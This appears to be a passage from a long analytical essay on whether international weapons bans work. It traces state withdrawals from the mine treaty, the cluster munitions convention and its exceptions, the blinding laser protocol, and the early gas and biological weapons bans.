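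One reading is that the norm fails as soon as a threat comes close. All five states had voted for the yearly UN resolution and condemned Russia's mines. In October 2024 Finland and the other Nordic countries jointly urged every state to join the treaty without delay, and less than six months later Finland announced that it was leaving. This reading also fits the fact that Finland and Poland became parties in 2012, when a Russian attack seemed remote. If governments accept a ban when they don't need the weapon and drop it when they do, their years of compliance reflect a lack of need rather than the ban's influence.

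The other reading is that the treaty bound these states so well that they had to leave before they could act. The Monitor reported no use, production or purchase of mines by any of them while they were parties. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have said that they will start making mines, which they need to do because they destroyed the ones they had. The treaty's withdrawal clause also explains why they left in peacetime. A party that is in an armed conflict when its six months' notice runs out stays bound until the conflict ends, so a government that fears an invasion and means to obey the law must leave early. When Finland's prime minister announced the withdrawal, he said that the country faced no immediate military threat. A government that planned to ignore the treaty in a war could have stayed in, kept its reputation and laid mines once the war began.

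Nearness to Russia doesn't explain the timing well. The full-scale invasion of Ukraine began in February 2022. That June the Finnish Defence Forces said they did not regard antipersonnel mines as a critical capability. Latvia's army advised against withdrawal in January 2024, and the commander of Estonia's forces told parliament in December 2024 that there was no military need for it. In March 2025 the Latvian and Estonian ministers recommended leaving. By then the United States had sent mines to Ukraine, a new administration in Washington had cast doubt on its commitment to defend Europe, and the neighbors were moving together. States can copy one another in leaving a treaty as well as in joining one, and a small state probably finds it easier to leave with others. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in and criticized the withdrawals.

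Each reading explains a different part of what happened. Fear of Russia gave these governments their motive for withdrawing, and the treaty determined how they withdrew, because they treated it as binding until the day it stopped applying to them. The withdrawals therefore show that the legal obligation is distinct from the stigma, since the obligation held in all five states while the stigma did not. Their ministers were willing to say openly that they might want mines, and other governments did little to penalize them for it. At least 22 parties and the group of African states voiced concern, but the campaign itself described the reaction as relatively muted.

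If leaving had few consequences, other states might have been tempted to leave too. By November 2026, according to MAG, no state beyond the first five had left, and Lebanon had joined the treaty, which then had 162 parties.

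## The ban on cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell, rocket or missile that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions or bomblets, over a wide area. Armies value it against troops and vehicles spread across open ground, which ordinary shells would have to hit one by one. It kills civilians near the target during the attack and others later, because some bomblets fail to explode and lie in the soil like mines. The United States introduced the modern form of the weapon in the Vietnam War, and bomblets from that period still kill people in Laos.

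The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans the use, production, transfer and stockpiling of these weapons. Like the mine treaty, it has no inspectorate, and the United States, Russia and China never joined. It is a harder test of whether stigma works, because fewer soldiers doubted the usefulness of cluster munitions than of mines.

### How praise built a majority

The campaign against cluster munitions began in the CCW, as the effort to regulate mines had. Israel's heavy use of them in Lebanon in the summer of 2006 made it urgent. By the count in the appendix to Petrova's *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, eight states supported an international instrument on the weapon that September, and the number rose to 30 over ten days at a CCW review conference in November. The conference did not agree to negotiate a ban, and Norway invited willing governments to do so elsewhere.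 In February 2007, 46 states promised in Oslo to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008, and 94 signed one there in December 2008.

Negotiators started by presuming that any weapon with submunitions was banned, so a government that wanted an exemption had to argue for it. The final text exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, but only if each one weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and engage a single target, and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. These conditions apply even if the manufacturer promises a low failure rate.

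Petrova argues that great-power opposition can help a norm take off, largely because it creates rewards for other countries that lead. If the great powers refuse to take part, a country such as Norway can lead and win a standing it would not have in talks run by Washington. Campaigners add to the reward by publicly praising the governments that move first. Petrova thinks that in the early phase these rewards matter more than the copying and pressure that Finnemore and Sikkink emphasized.

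Her counts support the claim that these cascades began early. The mine and cluster campaigns each had roughly 30 supporters, about 15 percent of the world's states, when Canada and Norway launched their separate negotiations. That is half the share that Finnemore and Sikkink proposed as a tipping point. Support for the Oslo declaration reached 64 states, a third of the UN's members, around May 2007. Growth then slowed, from 19 new states in the previous three months to 17 in the next nine, although the later count is of a different declaration.

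Like the one-third figure, her argument rests on campaigns that succeeded, and many of the same organizations ran both campaigns, so it can't show how often great-power opposition stops a norm from spreading. But leaving the CCW did affect the strength of the rule. The Heritage Foundation's *The United States Should Not Join the Convention on Cluster Munitions* recounts that the United States continued to negotiate there on a protocol that would have restricted only some types of cluster munition. That effort collapsed in 2011, after about fifty governments objected that the protocol would legally approve the newer types.

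### What members gave up

The treaty has 112 states parties. According to Mines Action Canada's (2026) summary of the main findings of the campaign's yearly *Cluster Munition Monitor*, 42 of them have destroyed all their declared stocks, a total of 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million submunitions. There has been no confirmed use by any party. Global Issues' *Ukraine records highest toll from cluster munitions for third year running* (2025) reports that 18 countries have stopped producing the weapon, and that all but Argentina are parties.

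Some of these states gave up a weapon they had recently used. British, French and American aircraft dropped 61,000 cluster bombs on Iraq and Kuwait in 1991, and British and American forces used nearly 13,000 cluster munitions in Iraq in 2003. Britain later destroyed its stock and, when it found some forgotten munitions, reported and destroyed those too. The selection effect therefore can't explain all of the members' restraint, though it explains more of it among the many members that never owned the weapon.

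### Arms makers and their investors

The ban also affected companies, including some in countries that never joined. Norway's government pension fund sold its shares in several makers of cluster munitions in 2005, before the negotiations began. In 2007 Belgium became the first country to forbid banks and funds from financing producers, and ten more countries later passed similar laws. These laws can affect an American or Israeli company that wants European shareholders, even though neither country has joined the treaty.

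In August 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, told investors that it would stop making them. Its sensor-fuzed weapon released 40 small warheads that searched for the heat of vehicles, and the company presented it as safer than older cluster bombs. Saudi Arabia had used it in Yemen, where researchers found warheads that had failed to explode, and in May the White House had blocked further transfers to the Saudis. Textron cited falling orders and a political environment that made it difficult to get government approval for foreign sales, but did not say that the weapon was wrong. The stigma affected Textron through the politicians who controlled its export licenses, which Schauer would call coercion.

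The Israeli case shows the limits of investor pressure. The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026) reports that Elbit Systems, a private company, acquired the maker of the M999, a new cluster shell, in 2018. Investors in countries that had signed the convention objected, and Elbit canceled the shell and pledged not to make cluster weapons. Meanwhile, the Israeli government had set up a state-owned company, Tomer, that was not bound by that pledge. The US Army adopted the M999 under another name, and in September 2025 the Pentagon signed a $210 million contract with Tomer to produce it. An army document from 2024 lists Elbit as a production partner, despite its pledge.

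South Korea's Hanwha similarly moved its cluster munitions business into a separate company in 2020. Disinvestment works on a company that needs foreign capital and has other products to protect. A state-owned firm with a guaranteed customer has much less to lose, so in Israel the pressure interrupted production for a few years, after which it resumed under a different owner.

### American limits and their exceptions

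The United States restricted its own cluster munitions while the treaty was taking shape. Congress first limited exports in December 2007, ten months after the Oslo declaration, according to Common Dreams' *Middle East and North Africa US cuts cluster bomb supply* (2009). It has renewed the limits every year since 2009. In June 2008, three weeks after negotiators in Dublin adopted the convention's text, Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered that, from 2019, the military stop using any cluster munition that left more than 1 percent of its bomblets unexploded.

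The timing suggests that Washington was responding to the treaty, which fits the partial adjustment that Bower describes among non-parties. But Gates's policy treated faulty bomblets as the problem, so a sufficiently reliable weapon would be acceptable. The convention's negotiators had rejected that approach, with some reason. The maker of Israel's M85 bomblet advertised a hazardous dud rate below 0.1 percent, but researchers studying the 2006 strikes in Lebanon found that about 10 percent had failed.

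The replacements were slow to arrive, and in 2017 the Pentagon dropped the deadline and decided to keep the old weapons until it had enough new ones. American forces last used cluster munitions on a large scale in Iraq in 2003, and researchers have documented only one American strike with them between then and 2023, in Yemen in 2009. As with mines, the United States had little need for them in the wars it was fighting.

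### Shells for Ukraine

In July 2023, when Ukraine was running short of ordinary artillery shells during an offensive, President Biden agreed to send cluster shells from American stocks. The Pentagon said that no more than 2.35 percent of their bomblets would fail to explode, which was still above Congress's limit. Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye seeks to transfer US cluster munitions to Ukraine* (2026) explains that Biden got around the limit through a law that lets the president approve aid he considers vital to American security. The administration announced at least seven transfers by October 2024 but never disclosed the quantities.

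Biden called the decision to send Ukraine cluster munitions very difficult, and officials stressed that Russia's bomblets failed to explode far more often than American ones. Ukraine promised in writing not to fire the shells into populated cities, and American officials later said that it had kept to the limits, according to Euromaidan Press' *Türkiye wants to send Ukraine old US-made cluster munitions*. In February 2022, Biden's press secretary had said that Russian use of the weapon, if confirmed, would potentially be a war crime. The stigma obliged the administration to justify the transfer but did not prevent it.

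The convention requires its parties to do their best to discourage others from using cluster munitions. Most American allies that had joined it did little more than restate their own positions. Canada, Spain and New Zealand said they opposed the weapon. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said Britain had signed a treaty that discouraged its use. Germany's government said it was sure Washington had not decided lightly, and its president said Germany should not stand in the way. No ally imposed noticeable consequences on the United States, and a public quarrel would have hurt Ukraine.

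The treaty also made it easier for them to stay quiet, because one article lets parties take part in military operations with non-parties that might use the weapon. UnHerd (2023) describes Britain as a driving force behind these clauses, which by its account permit training and logistical support. The mine treaty had made joint operations awkward for American commanders, and the cluster convention removed much of that pressure. In 2024 German television reported that some of the shells had come from an American depot in Germany, a party to the convention.

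### Denial and open use

Researchers documented Russian cluster munition attacks in Ukraine from the first day of the 2022 invasion, but Russia denied them. In July 2023, after the United States announced that it would send cluster munitions to Ukraine, Vladimir Putin falsely claimed that Russia had not yet used any. He said that Russia had plenty and would be entitled to respond in kind. He also said that their use should count as a crime, which conceded the norm against them.

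Ukraine first invoked the norm against cluster munitions and later defended an exception to it. Early in 2023 its ambassador in Ankara, Vasyl Bodnar, denied a report that Türkiye had secretly sent it such weapons. Ukrinform's *Ambassador Bodnar denies claims Turkey sending cluster bombs to Ukraine* quotes him as saying that international law prohibits them and that Kyiv complies. Ukraine had not joined the convention and was not bound by it, and there was evidence that its forces had already used cluster munitions. Six months later Ukraine welcomed the American shells and published rules for firing them.

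Türkiye has come closest to using the norm as cover. Bianet's *Turkey plans to send cluster munitions to Ukraine, US Congress records show* reports that the Turkish government denied the secret shipment and told the convention's parties in 2023 that it had not used, made, imported or transferred cluster munitions since 2005 and did not intend to. It took the same position in 2024. In August 2026 the US State Department notified Congress that Türkiye had asked to send Ukraine old stocks containing more than 10 million bomblets, and that Washington was prepared to authorize the transfer. According to Nazli (2026), in *Ankara ‘incompetence’ exposes sensitive US arms sale to Ukraine*, the Turkish newspaper *Cumhuriyet* attributed the publicity to a bureaucratic blunder. The earlier shipment remains unproven. Photographs showed Turkish-made shells in Ukrainian hands, but import records listed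 a Romanian trading company as the shipper.

Private companies from Bulgaria, a party to the treaty, would help carry out the planned transfer, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the latest *Monitor*. Bulgaria destroyed its own stocks in 2023.

Support for the ban in the UN General Assembly is a poor guide to a state's conduct. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Draft Review Document on the implementation of the Lausanne Action Plan* (2026) lists twenty non-parties that regularly vote for the yearly resolution backing the treaty. The list includes China, as well as Thailand, which fired cluster munitions into Cambodia during the border fighting of July 2025 and appeared to admit it. In December 2025, 138 states voted for the resolution, and only Russia and the United States voted against it, the United States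 for the first time.

Iran used cluster munitions repeatedly against Israel in 2026. The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) describes three attacks that killed at least eight people. Reports that Israel used the weapon in Lebanon, and that Israel or the United States used it in Iran, remain unconfirmed. In 2025, Israel had protested that an Iranian missile carried submunitions, a few months before Israel signed a contract to make cluster shells for the Pentagon. The Cluster Munition Coalition (2025) cites that protest, and Cambodia's against Thailand, as evidence that the stigma influences states outside the treaty. The evidence is weak because governments condemn any weapon used against them, but Israel's protest at least shows that its officials expected other governments to regard cluster munitions as shameful.

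### Lithuania leaves

Lithuania, which had never owned cluster munitions, gave notice in September 2024 and on March 6, 2025 became the first state to leave the convention. Its defense minister argued that a country preparing to defend itself should not announce which weapons it would refuse to use. The war in Ukraine had also convinced many officials that cluster munitions were effective. JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban* reports that 47 countries formally condemned the decision. Twelve days after the withdrawal took effect, Lithuania and three neighbors recommended leaving the mine treaty as well.

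The convention's members had worried about that kind of precedent, but no other state has left since, and Vanuatu joined in September 2025, bringing membership back to 112. The lack of further exits is partly a selection effect, because most of the European states that feared Russia enough to give up the mine ban (Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Finland) had never joined the cluster convention.

Opinion is also shifting inside countries that remain in the treaty. *Withdrawal symptoms*, from the newsletter spoileralerts, reports that claims about the weapons' battlefield value have spread in Sweden, Denmark, Germany and Britain. In Norway, where the treaty originated, the chair of the parliament's foreign affairs and defense committee has called mines and cluster munitions the most potent means of protecting freedom.

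### The price of use

Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026), and 87 percent of those whose status researchers could establish were civilians. Humanity & Inclusion (2026) calls this the second-highest yearly total since the *Monitor* began. Attacks in Ukraine and Myanmar caused 946 of the casualties, and leftover bomblets caused the rest. At least 927 casualties were in Ukraine.

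Restraint by members plainly did not lead Russia to use more cluster munitions, since Russia would have shelled Ukrainian cities whatever Britain had done with its stockpile. In Russia's case, then, these figures do not mean that the ban only moved use of the weapon to states outside it. Fewer countries now use cluster munitions, but they include most of the states fighting large wars. If Britain, France and Germany had kept their cluster munitions, they might well have sent some to Ukraine, so casualties could have been higher without the ban.

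The ban did change who supplied cluster munitions, however. European parties had destroyed their stocks and could not legally send any, so Ukraine turned to the United States, and later Türkiye offered its old shells. Production likewise moved from Elbit to Tomer. In both cases the ban had removed willing sellers, but a buyer with an urgent need or a large budget found others.

The stigma made governments that care about their reputation among the treaty's members more reluctant to use or supply cluster munitions. The United States stopped most exports for about fifteen years and had to find a legal exception before resuming them, and Türkiye felt it had to keep promising restraint. But the stigma did not outweigh the needs of an army running out of shells, and it seems to have had little effect on Russia, Myanmar and Iran.

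## The ban on blinding lasers

In October 1995 the members of the CCW banned blinding lasers, which no army had yet used in battle. Armies had used mines and cluster munitions for decades before governments banned them. A blinding laser sends a low-energy beam into a person's eyes, which focus it onto the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back. The silent beam can destroy part of the retina in a fraction of a second, and no treatment restores the lost sight.

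The ban, Protocol IV to the CCW, took effect in July 1998. The United Nations treaty record, *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, lists 109 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. These three countries stayed out of the mine and cluster treaties but accepted this ban, which provides no way to check whether they comply.

### What the protocol covers

Article 1 forbids states to use, or transfer to anyone, lasers designed to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of the weapon's combat functions. Doswald-Beck (1996), a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) who followed the talks in Vienna, explains the origin of this wording in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. An earlier draft covered only weapons "specifically designed" to blind. French delegates took this to mean designed for nothing else, which would have let a manufacturer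 escape the ban by giving the weapon a second use. American delegates said the ban applied if blinding was one of the weapon's functions, and the ICRC persuaded the conference to write that into the text.

Article 1 protects only the naked eye and eyes behind glasses or contact lenses. Article 3 permits blinding as a side effect of other military uses of lasers, such as measuring distances, guiding bombs or targeting optical equipment. Article 2 requires states to take feasible precautions against such injuries, including training.

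These clauses leave it unclear whether a soldier looking through binoculars is protected. The beam leaves the binoculars undamaged but passes through them, magnified, into the eye. In *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, Arkin (1995) concluded that the letter of the protocol prohibits only lasers used against the naked eye. Doswald-Beck argues that this kind of blinding is deliberate, so an exception for incidental harm cannot excuse it. Peters, who attended the conference for Human Rights Watch, agrees in *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996). Their reading is more natural, but the protocol creates no body that could settle the question.

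Article 4 defines permanent blindness partly by an eye chart. Vision must be worse than 20/200 with both eyes, so someone who loses the sight of only one eye does not count as blind. An eye specialist told the delegates that the chart measures blur, whereas a laser destroys patches of the retina, but several delegations insisted on a number.

The protocol does not forbid states from developing, making or stockpiling blinding lasers. Ten states wanted to ban production. Four states objected that a production ban would need verification and that there was no time to negotiate it, and the committee's chairman agreed that it would require intrusive inspections. Inspections would have been difficult because many ordinary rangefinders work at wavelengths that damage the retina. Austria also proposed a clause requiring parties to consult one another about compliance, but the delegates ran out of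 time for that too.

### Washington's reversal

Sweden proposed a ban as early as 1973, according to Arkin, but for two decades few governments took an interest. Many thought the weapon was science fiction. In 1994 the ICRC published a brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. An article on the ICRC's law and policy blog calls this tactic "borrowed shock", because campaigners used the horror of an old weapon to create urgency about a new one. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol, and only the United States opposed having one at all.

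The United States had the most to give up. By one estimate it had spent more than $400 million on battlefield laser weapons, though it had not fully fielded any. The most advanced was the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), which was mounted on a rifle and could blind a person up to a kilometer away. The Army planned to buy about 2,500 of them at $85,000 to $100,000 each. Army lawyers had concluded in 1988 that blinding an enemy soldier with a laser was lawful and did not cause unnecessary suffering.

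In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programs, and on July 31 fifty-one members of Congress urged the Pentagon to change its policy. On August 31 the Army awarded a $16.8 million contract for the first units of the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS). The next day Defense Secretary William Perry prohibited the use of lasers specifically designed to blind permanently and announced support for a treaty. On October 5, while delegates in Vienna were finishing the text, the Pentagon canceled the LCMS.

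The campaign and the approaching conference can explain why the program ended when it did, but the weapon's military value cannot, since it was as useful on October 5 as it had been on August 31. However, the protocol required the United States to do little more than it had already decided to do, because American delegates supplied much of the wording of Article 1 from Perry's new policy.

That November, the Army tried to narrow the ban with a legal memorandum claiming that the conference had not made it illegal to blind an individual enemy soldier. Two members of Congress protested that this would make the protocol meaningless. In May 1996 Perry rejected the Army's reading and said the Pentagon did not intend to spend money developing weapons it could not use. The United States observed the rule for more than a decade before becoming a party in 2009.

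### The ZM-87

The other weapon close to the market in 1995 was the ZM-87, a portable, tripod-mounted "laser disturber" from the Chinese state-owned company Norinco. According to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), Norinco exhibited it at an arms fair in the Philippines that spring, with a sales leaflet advertising its ability to "injure or dizzy" the eyes of an enemy combatant. The leaflet would have been strong evidence that the weapon's design was forbidden under Article 1. China had taken no public position on a ban, but it agreed to negotiate in Vienna and welcomed the result. Doswald-Beck reported in 1996 that Norinco appeared to have withdrawn the weapon.

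The ZM-87 may have reappeared in Korea. In March 2003 a laser illuminated two American Army helicopters near the demilitarized zone. UPI's *N. Korea fired laser at troops* (2003) relays a *Washington Times* report in which officials blamed North Korea and said the weapon resembled a Chinese laser gun. Nobody was hurt, and an Army spokesperson said it was unknown whether North Korean forces were responsible. If the laser was a ZM-87, Norinco or someone else had exported it, but this would have broken the protocol only if China transferred it after accepting the ban in November 1998. No public evidence dates the sale. North Korea has never joined the CCW.

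Chinese companies have continued to make laser guns. Futurism's *Chinese Military's Blinding Laser Weapons Violate International Agreement* lists four guns that appeared in Chinese state media, two of them with names translated as "Blinding Laser Weapon". The headline is overstated, because the protocol does not forbid making such weapons and a translated name is weak evidence of what a laser does to the eye.

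### Dazzlers and encounters at sea

A dazzler is a laser meant to overwhelm someone's sight without lasting harm. According to The National Interest's *China's Laser Guns*, neither the American nor the Chinese military reads the protocol as banning dazzlers. But a beam that dazzles at one range will blind at a shorter one. American and British troops used dazzlers in Iraq and Afghanistan. Vice reports that friendly-fire accidents in Iraq in 2009 blinded one American soldier in one eye and forced the evacuation of three others.

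Rival navies and air forces have also used lasers to harass each other, a practice older than the protocol. Peters describes four incidents involving Soviet ships and American aircraft in October and November 1989, months after the two governments had signed an agreement against such acts in peacetime but before it took effect. The best-known later cases are similar.

| Date | Reported incident | Response |
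| --- | --- | --- |
| 1997 | The crew of a Canadian helicopter reported eye injuries after flying near a Russian merchant ship, the *Kapitan Man* | Investigators never confirmed that there was a laser aboard |
| 2018 | The Pentagon said lasers from China's base in Djibouti had slightly injured two American airmen | China denied it |
| 2020 | The US Navy said a Chinese destroyer had pointed a laser at a patrol aircraft west of Guam | China disputed the account |
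| 2022 | Australia said a Chinese warship had pointed a laser at one of its patrol aircraft | China rejected the accusation |
| 2023 | The Philippines said a Chinese coast guard laser had temporarily blinded a ship's crew | China said its crew had used the laser to measure distance and speed |
| July 2025 | Germany said a Chinese warship had pointed a laser at its aircraft over the Red Sea | China denied it |
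| November 2025 | Britain said a Russian spy ship had pointed lasers at air force pilots | Russia dismissed the accusation |

None of these cases proves a violation. Most of the reported effects were temporary, and the incidents took place outside armed conflict, where the protocol may not apply. Austria wanted it to cover peacetime too, but the delegates agreed only on armed conflict. No accused government claimed a right to damage anyone's eyes, which suggests that the norm has some force. But China's answer in 2023 shows how a government can use the exceptions as cover. Militaries have many lawful uses for a rangefinder, and people hit by a laser can't easily tell whether it came from a rangefinder or a dazzler.

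### Stigma or a weapon nobody needed

Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum, treats the protocol as proof that a preemptive ban, one adopted before a weapon spreads, can hold. It argues that stigma may have helped keep blinding lasers out of production and combat, even in states that never joined. Campaigners against autonomous weapons cite the protocol as a model, an approach Rosert and Sauer (2020) criticize in *How not to stop the killer robots*. A draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also cites it as a precedent.

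Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, accepts that the ban succeeded but argues that it is a poor model for a ban on autonomous weapons. She combined her own historical study with one by Sean Watts to list twelve features that make a ban more likely to succeed, such as an ineffective weapon, another way for armies to do the same job, or violations that are easy to identify. Most of these features favored the laser ban. States knew exactly what they were giving up, and dazzlers could often achieve the same result. In terms of the game from the first section, a state that built the lasers alone would have gained so little that almost any stigma would have deterred it.

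Human Rights Watch had anticipated part of Crootof's objection in the memorandum she was answering. It granted that autonomous weapons might transform warfare, whereas blinding lasers would not have, and concluded that this made a ban on autonomous weapons more urgent. That reply misses her point, because a weapon's power gives states a reason to refuse or break a ban as well as a reason to want one.

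Much of the military evidence supports Crootof. A laser needs a clear line of sight, smoke and dust weaken it, and the operator often can't tell whether the beam has hit anyone. Troops took prototypes to the 1991 Gulf War but never used them. The Pentagon had canceled two earlier programs in 1983 and 1986, long before any treaty. Jan Lodal, a Pentagon official, gave both explanations for the 1995 reversal when he said that blinding was something people were "uncomfortable with and for which there were no ascertainable military requirements." But American studies had called laser weapons highly effective, and the Army was ready to buy thousands.

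Neither explanation can win simply because armies have not used the weapon, since both predict that. Evidence could separate them where the two forces pull apart:

- **States that feel little stigma.** If the weapon were useful, they should have built and used it. In the mid-1990s the Pentagon believed that Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria wanted to convert commercial lasers for use against eyes and sensors. The incident of 2003 is the best-known suspected result. Russia has used mines and cluster munitions heavily in Ukraine despite wide condemnation, yet there is no well-documented case there of a laser built to blind soldiers. This favors Crootof, though Russia accepted Protocol IV and never joined the other two treaties, so legal obligation may also have played a part.
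- **Lawful substitutes.** If only the rule restrained states, they should have moved to the nearest permitted laser. If stigma covered blinding in general, they should have avoided those too. The Pentagon canceled the LCMS even though its official purpose was to attack optical equipment, which Article 3 allows, and Doswald-Beck took this as a sign that states were following the spirit of the ban. China later fitted its Type 99 tank with a laser against enemy sights that could blind a gunner, which points the other way.
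- **Choices with usefulness held constant.** David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Lauren Sukin asked Americans to judge hypothetical strikes that varied in civilian casualties, effectiveness and type of weapon. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?*, the type of weapon still mattered when the other two were equal. That is evidence of stigma, but among the public, not among the officers who choose weapons.

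On this evidence, the ban has lasted mostly because blinding lasers have little military value, and the United States stopped when it did because of the campaign. The Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026) instead credits timing, because governments clearly prohibited the weapon before it entered arsenals, which they had failed to do with mines. But timing is hard to separate from usefulness, since armies adopt useful weapons early.

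### The shadow effect

Banning one weapon can make similar weapons look acceptable. The political scientist Elvira Rosert, building on work by Nina Tannenwald, studies this shadow effect as the "permissive effects" of norms. According to Peace Research Institute Frankfurt's *Permissive Effects of International Norms*, she proposes that the norms against incendiary weapons and antipersonnel mines helped delay a norm against cluster munitions.

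Protocol IV forbids a laser that blinds a soldier for life but permits one that burns the soldier to death, a distinction Crootof calls "morally bizarre". Several militaries are now buying high-energy lasers. In November 2025 Britain awarded a £316 million contract for DragonFire, a 50-kilowatt laser for its warships, and Janes reports that Norinco, the company behind the ZM-87, is marketing a system of similar power. The ban probably did little to bring these weapons about. Their makers sell them mainly to shoot down drones and missiles, and governments would want to do that even without the ban.

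The history of dazzlers fits the shadow effect better. In January 1995, before the ban, the American commander in Somalia, Anthony Zinni, refused to let troops use experimental lasers even to dazzle people. A decade later, American soldiers were using dazzlers in Iraq under a policy that condemned only permanent blindness. The ban was not the only reason for the change, since commanders in Iraq also wanted a way to stop approaching drivers without shooting them. But the ban had moved the legal line to permanent injury, so aiming a laser at someone's eyes could now be seen as the humane option.

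## Poison gas and biological weapons: bans that hid violations

Governments banned both gas shells and blinding lasers before any army had used them. The laser ban has held for three decades, but the gas ban, adopted at The Hague in 1899, held for less than sixteen years. Germany used gas openly and afterward used the ban's wording as an excuse. The Soviet Union helped write the 1972 ban on biological weapons, signed it, and went on to run the largest germ weapons program in history. That ban helped the Soviet Union more than the gas ban had helped Germany, because the Soviet signature gave other countries a reason not to look closely.

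### Chlorine from cylinders

The parties to the 1899 declaration promised not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The promise applied only in wars among the parties and lapsed if a non-party joined the fighting (ICRC, *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*). Rutherford (1999) points out in *The Hague and Ottawa Conventions* that the declaration had no verification. The United States and Britain refused to sign, though Britain joined in 1907. Germany was reluctant, partly to protect the business of the arms maker Krupp, but it signed.

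Both sides tried irritant chemicals early in the First World War. French troops had grenades and rifle cartridges that gave off stinging vapor, and Germany fired irritant shells at the French in October 1914 and at the Russians in January 1915. The shells were ineffective, according to 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare*. The chemist Fritz Haber then proposed releasing chlorine from steel cylinders and letting the wind carry it. On April 22, 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 cylinders along six kilometers of front. The cloud reportedly killed about 1,000 soldiers, none of whom had gas masks, and the line broke. The German command had doubted the weapon and had too few reserves ready to exploit the gap.

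A cylinder is not a projectile, so the attack arguably fell outside the declaration. Haber made this argument to a committee of the German parliament after the war, adding that Germany's gas shells also contained explosive, so spreading gas was not their sole purpose. But he would have preferred shells, and accepted cylinders because the army needed to save ammunition, not because of the declaration's wording. Another Hague rule prohibited poison and poisoned weapons however an army delivered them, so German lawyers later had to claim that gas was not poison.

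The army's expectations about retaliation better explain Germany's decision to use gas. According to *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War* (Jones, 2015), the Germans believed the Allies lacked the chemical industry to retaliate. In the game from the first section, Germany expected to be the lone builder. Two senior commanders objected on moral and military grounds, but the chief of the general staff, Erich von Falkenhayn, overruled them. Britain attacked with chlorine five months after Germany did. By the end of the war, chemical shells made up about half of German artillery fire and about a third of French. By one count, gas killed some 90,000 soldiers and injured 1.3 million.

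Germany also defended itself by accusing France. The *German Statement on the Use of Poison Gas*, a press report of June 25, 1915, reproduced a February instruction from the French War Ministry on using gas grenades and called French indignation hypocritical. The charge had some basis, since the French weapons were projectiles and the German cylinders were not, but the French instruction described vapors that irritated the eyes and throat and were not deadly in small quantities, while the German gas cloud was lethal.

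Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to leave traces such as accusations that the enemy used gas first, yet this norm restrained nobody. The Allies called their own use of gas a reprisal, so each side could cite the other's breach as a reason to continue. Historians have found no formal protest from a neutral government, and the ICRC did not appeal to the armies to stop until February 1918. By then the 1899 Hague declaration no longer applied, because the United States had entered the war without having signed it.

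This history counts against the idea that the laser ban has lasted because it came early. The gas ban came just as early, but by 1915 the German command was looking for any way to break the deadlock in the trenches, and no army has wanted blinding lasers as badly.

### A ban on use alone

After the war, governments tried to write a stronger rule but faced the dual-use problem, in which the same materials serve peaceful and military purposes. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) describes how delegates to a conference on the arms trade looked for a way to separate war gases from industrial chemicals and found none, because the compounds were the same. Smaller states also feared that a trade ban would leave them without gas while countries with large chemical industries made their own. The delegates settled for a one-page protocol that banned the use of poison gas and, at Poland's urging,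 bacteria in war, but still allowed states to develop and stockpile both.

Many governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind, which made the protocol a promise not to use these weapons first. In 1938 the Soviet defense chief, Kliment Voroshilov, said that his country would keep its word but was "fully prepared" to use gas and germs against an enemy that used them. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that Soviet leaders considered the remark a gross indiscretion because it revealed that the country had such weapons. Possession was legal at the time, but they wanted the world to think that only capitalist states prepared for germ warfare.

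Zanders credits the Geneva Protocol with limiting chemical warfare and almost entirely preventing the use of disease as a weapon. Fear of retaliation can explain the restraint in Europe during the Second World War about as well. Japan, which had signed the protocol without ratifying it, used both kinds of weapon in China, which could not retaliate with the same weapons.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

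On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons program. Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, though earlier talks had always combined them with chemical weapons. Leitenberg writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the British draft banned research and provided for on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions from the final text. The Biological Weapons Convention, which was signed in April 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans the development, production, stockpiling and transfer of biological weapons. A party that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

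The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons program at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The program dated from 1928, so the treaty did not cause it. Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the program with Leitenberg, attributes the expansion largely to two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, wanted money to help Soviet biology catch up. It had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov reportedly said that the party would refuse to fund ten medicines but would fully support one weapon. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military program, needed an answer to officers who thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless.

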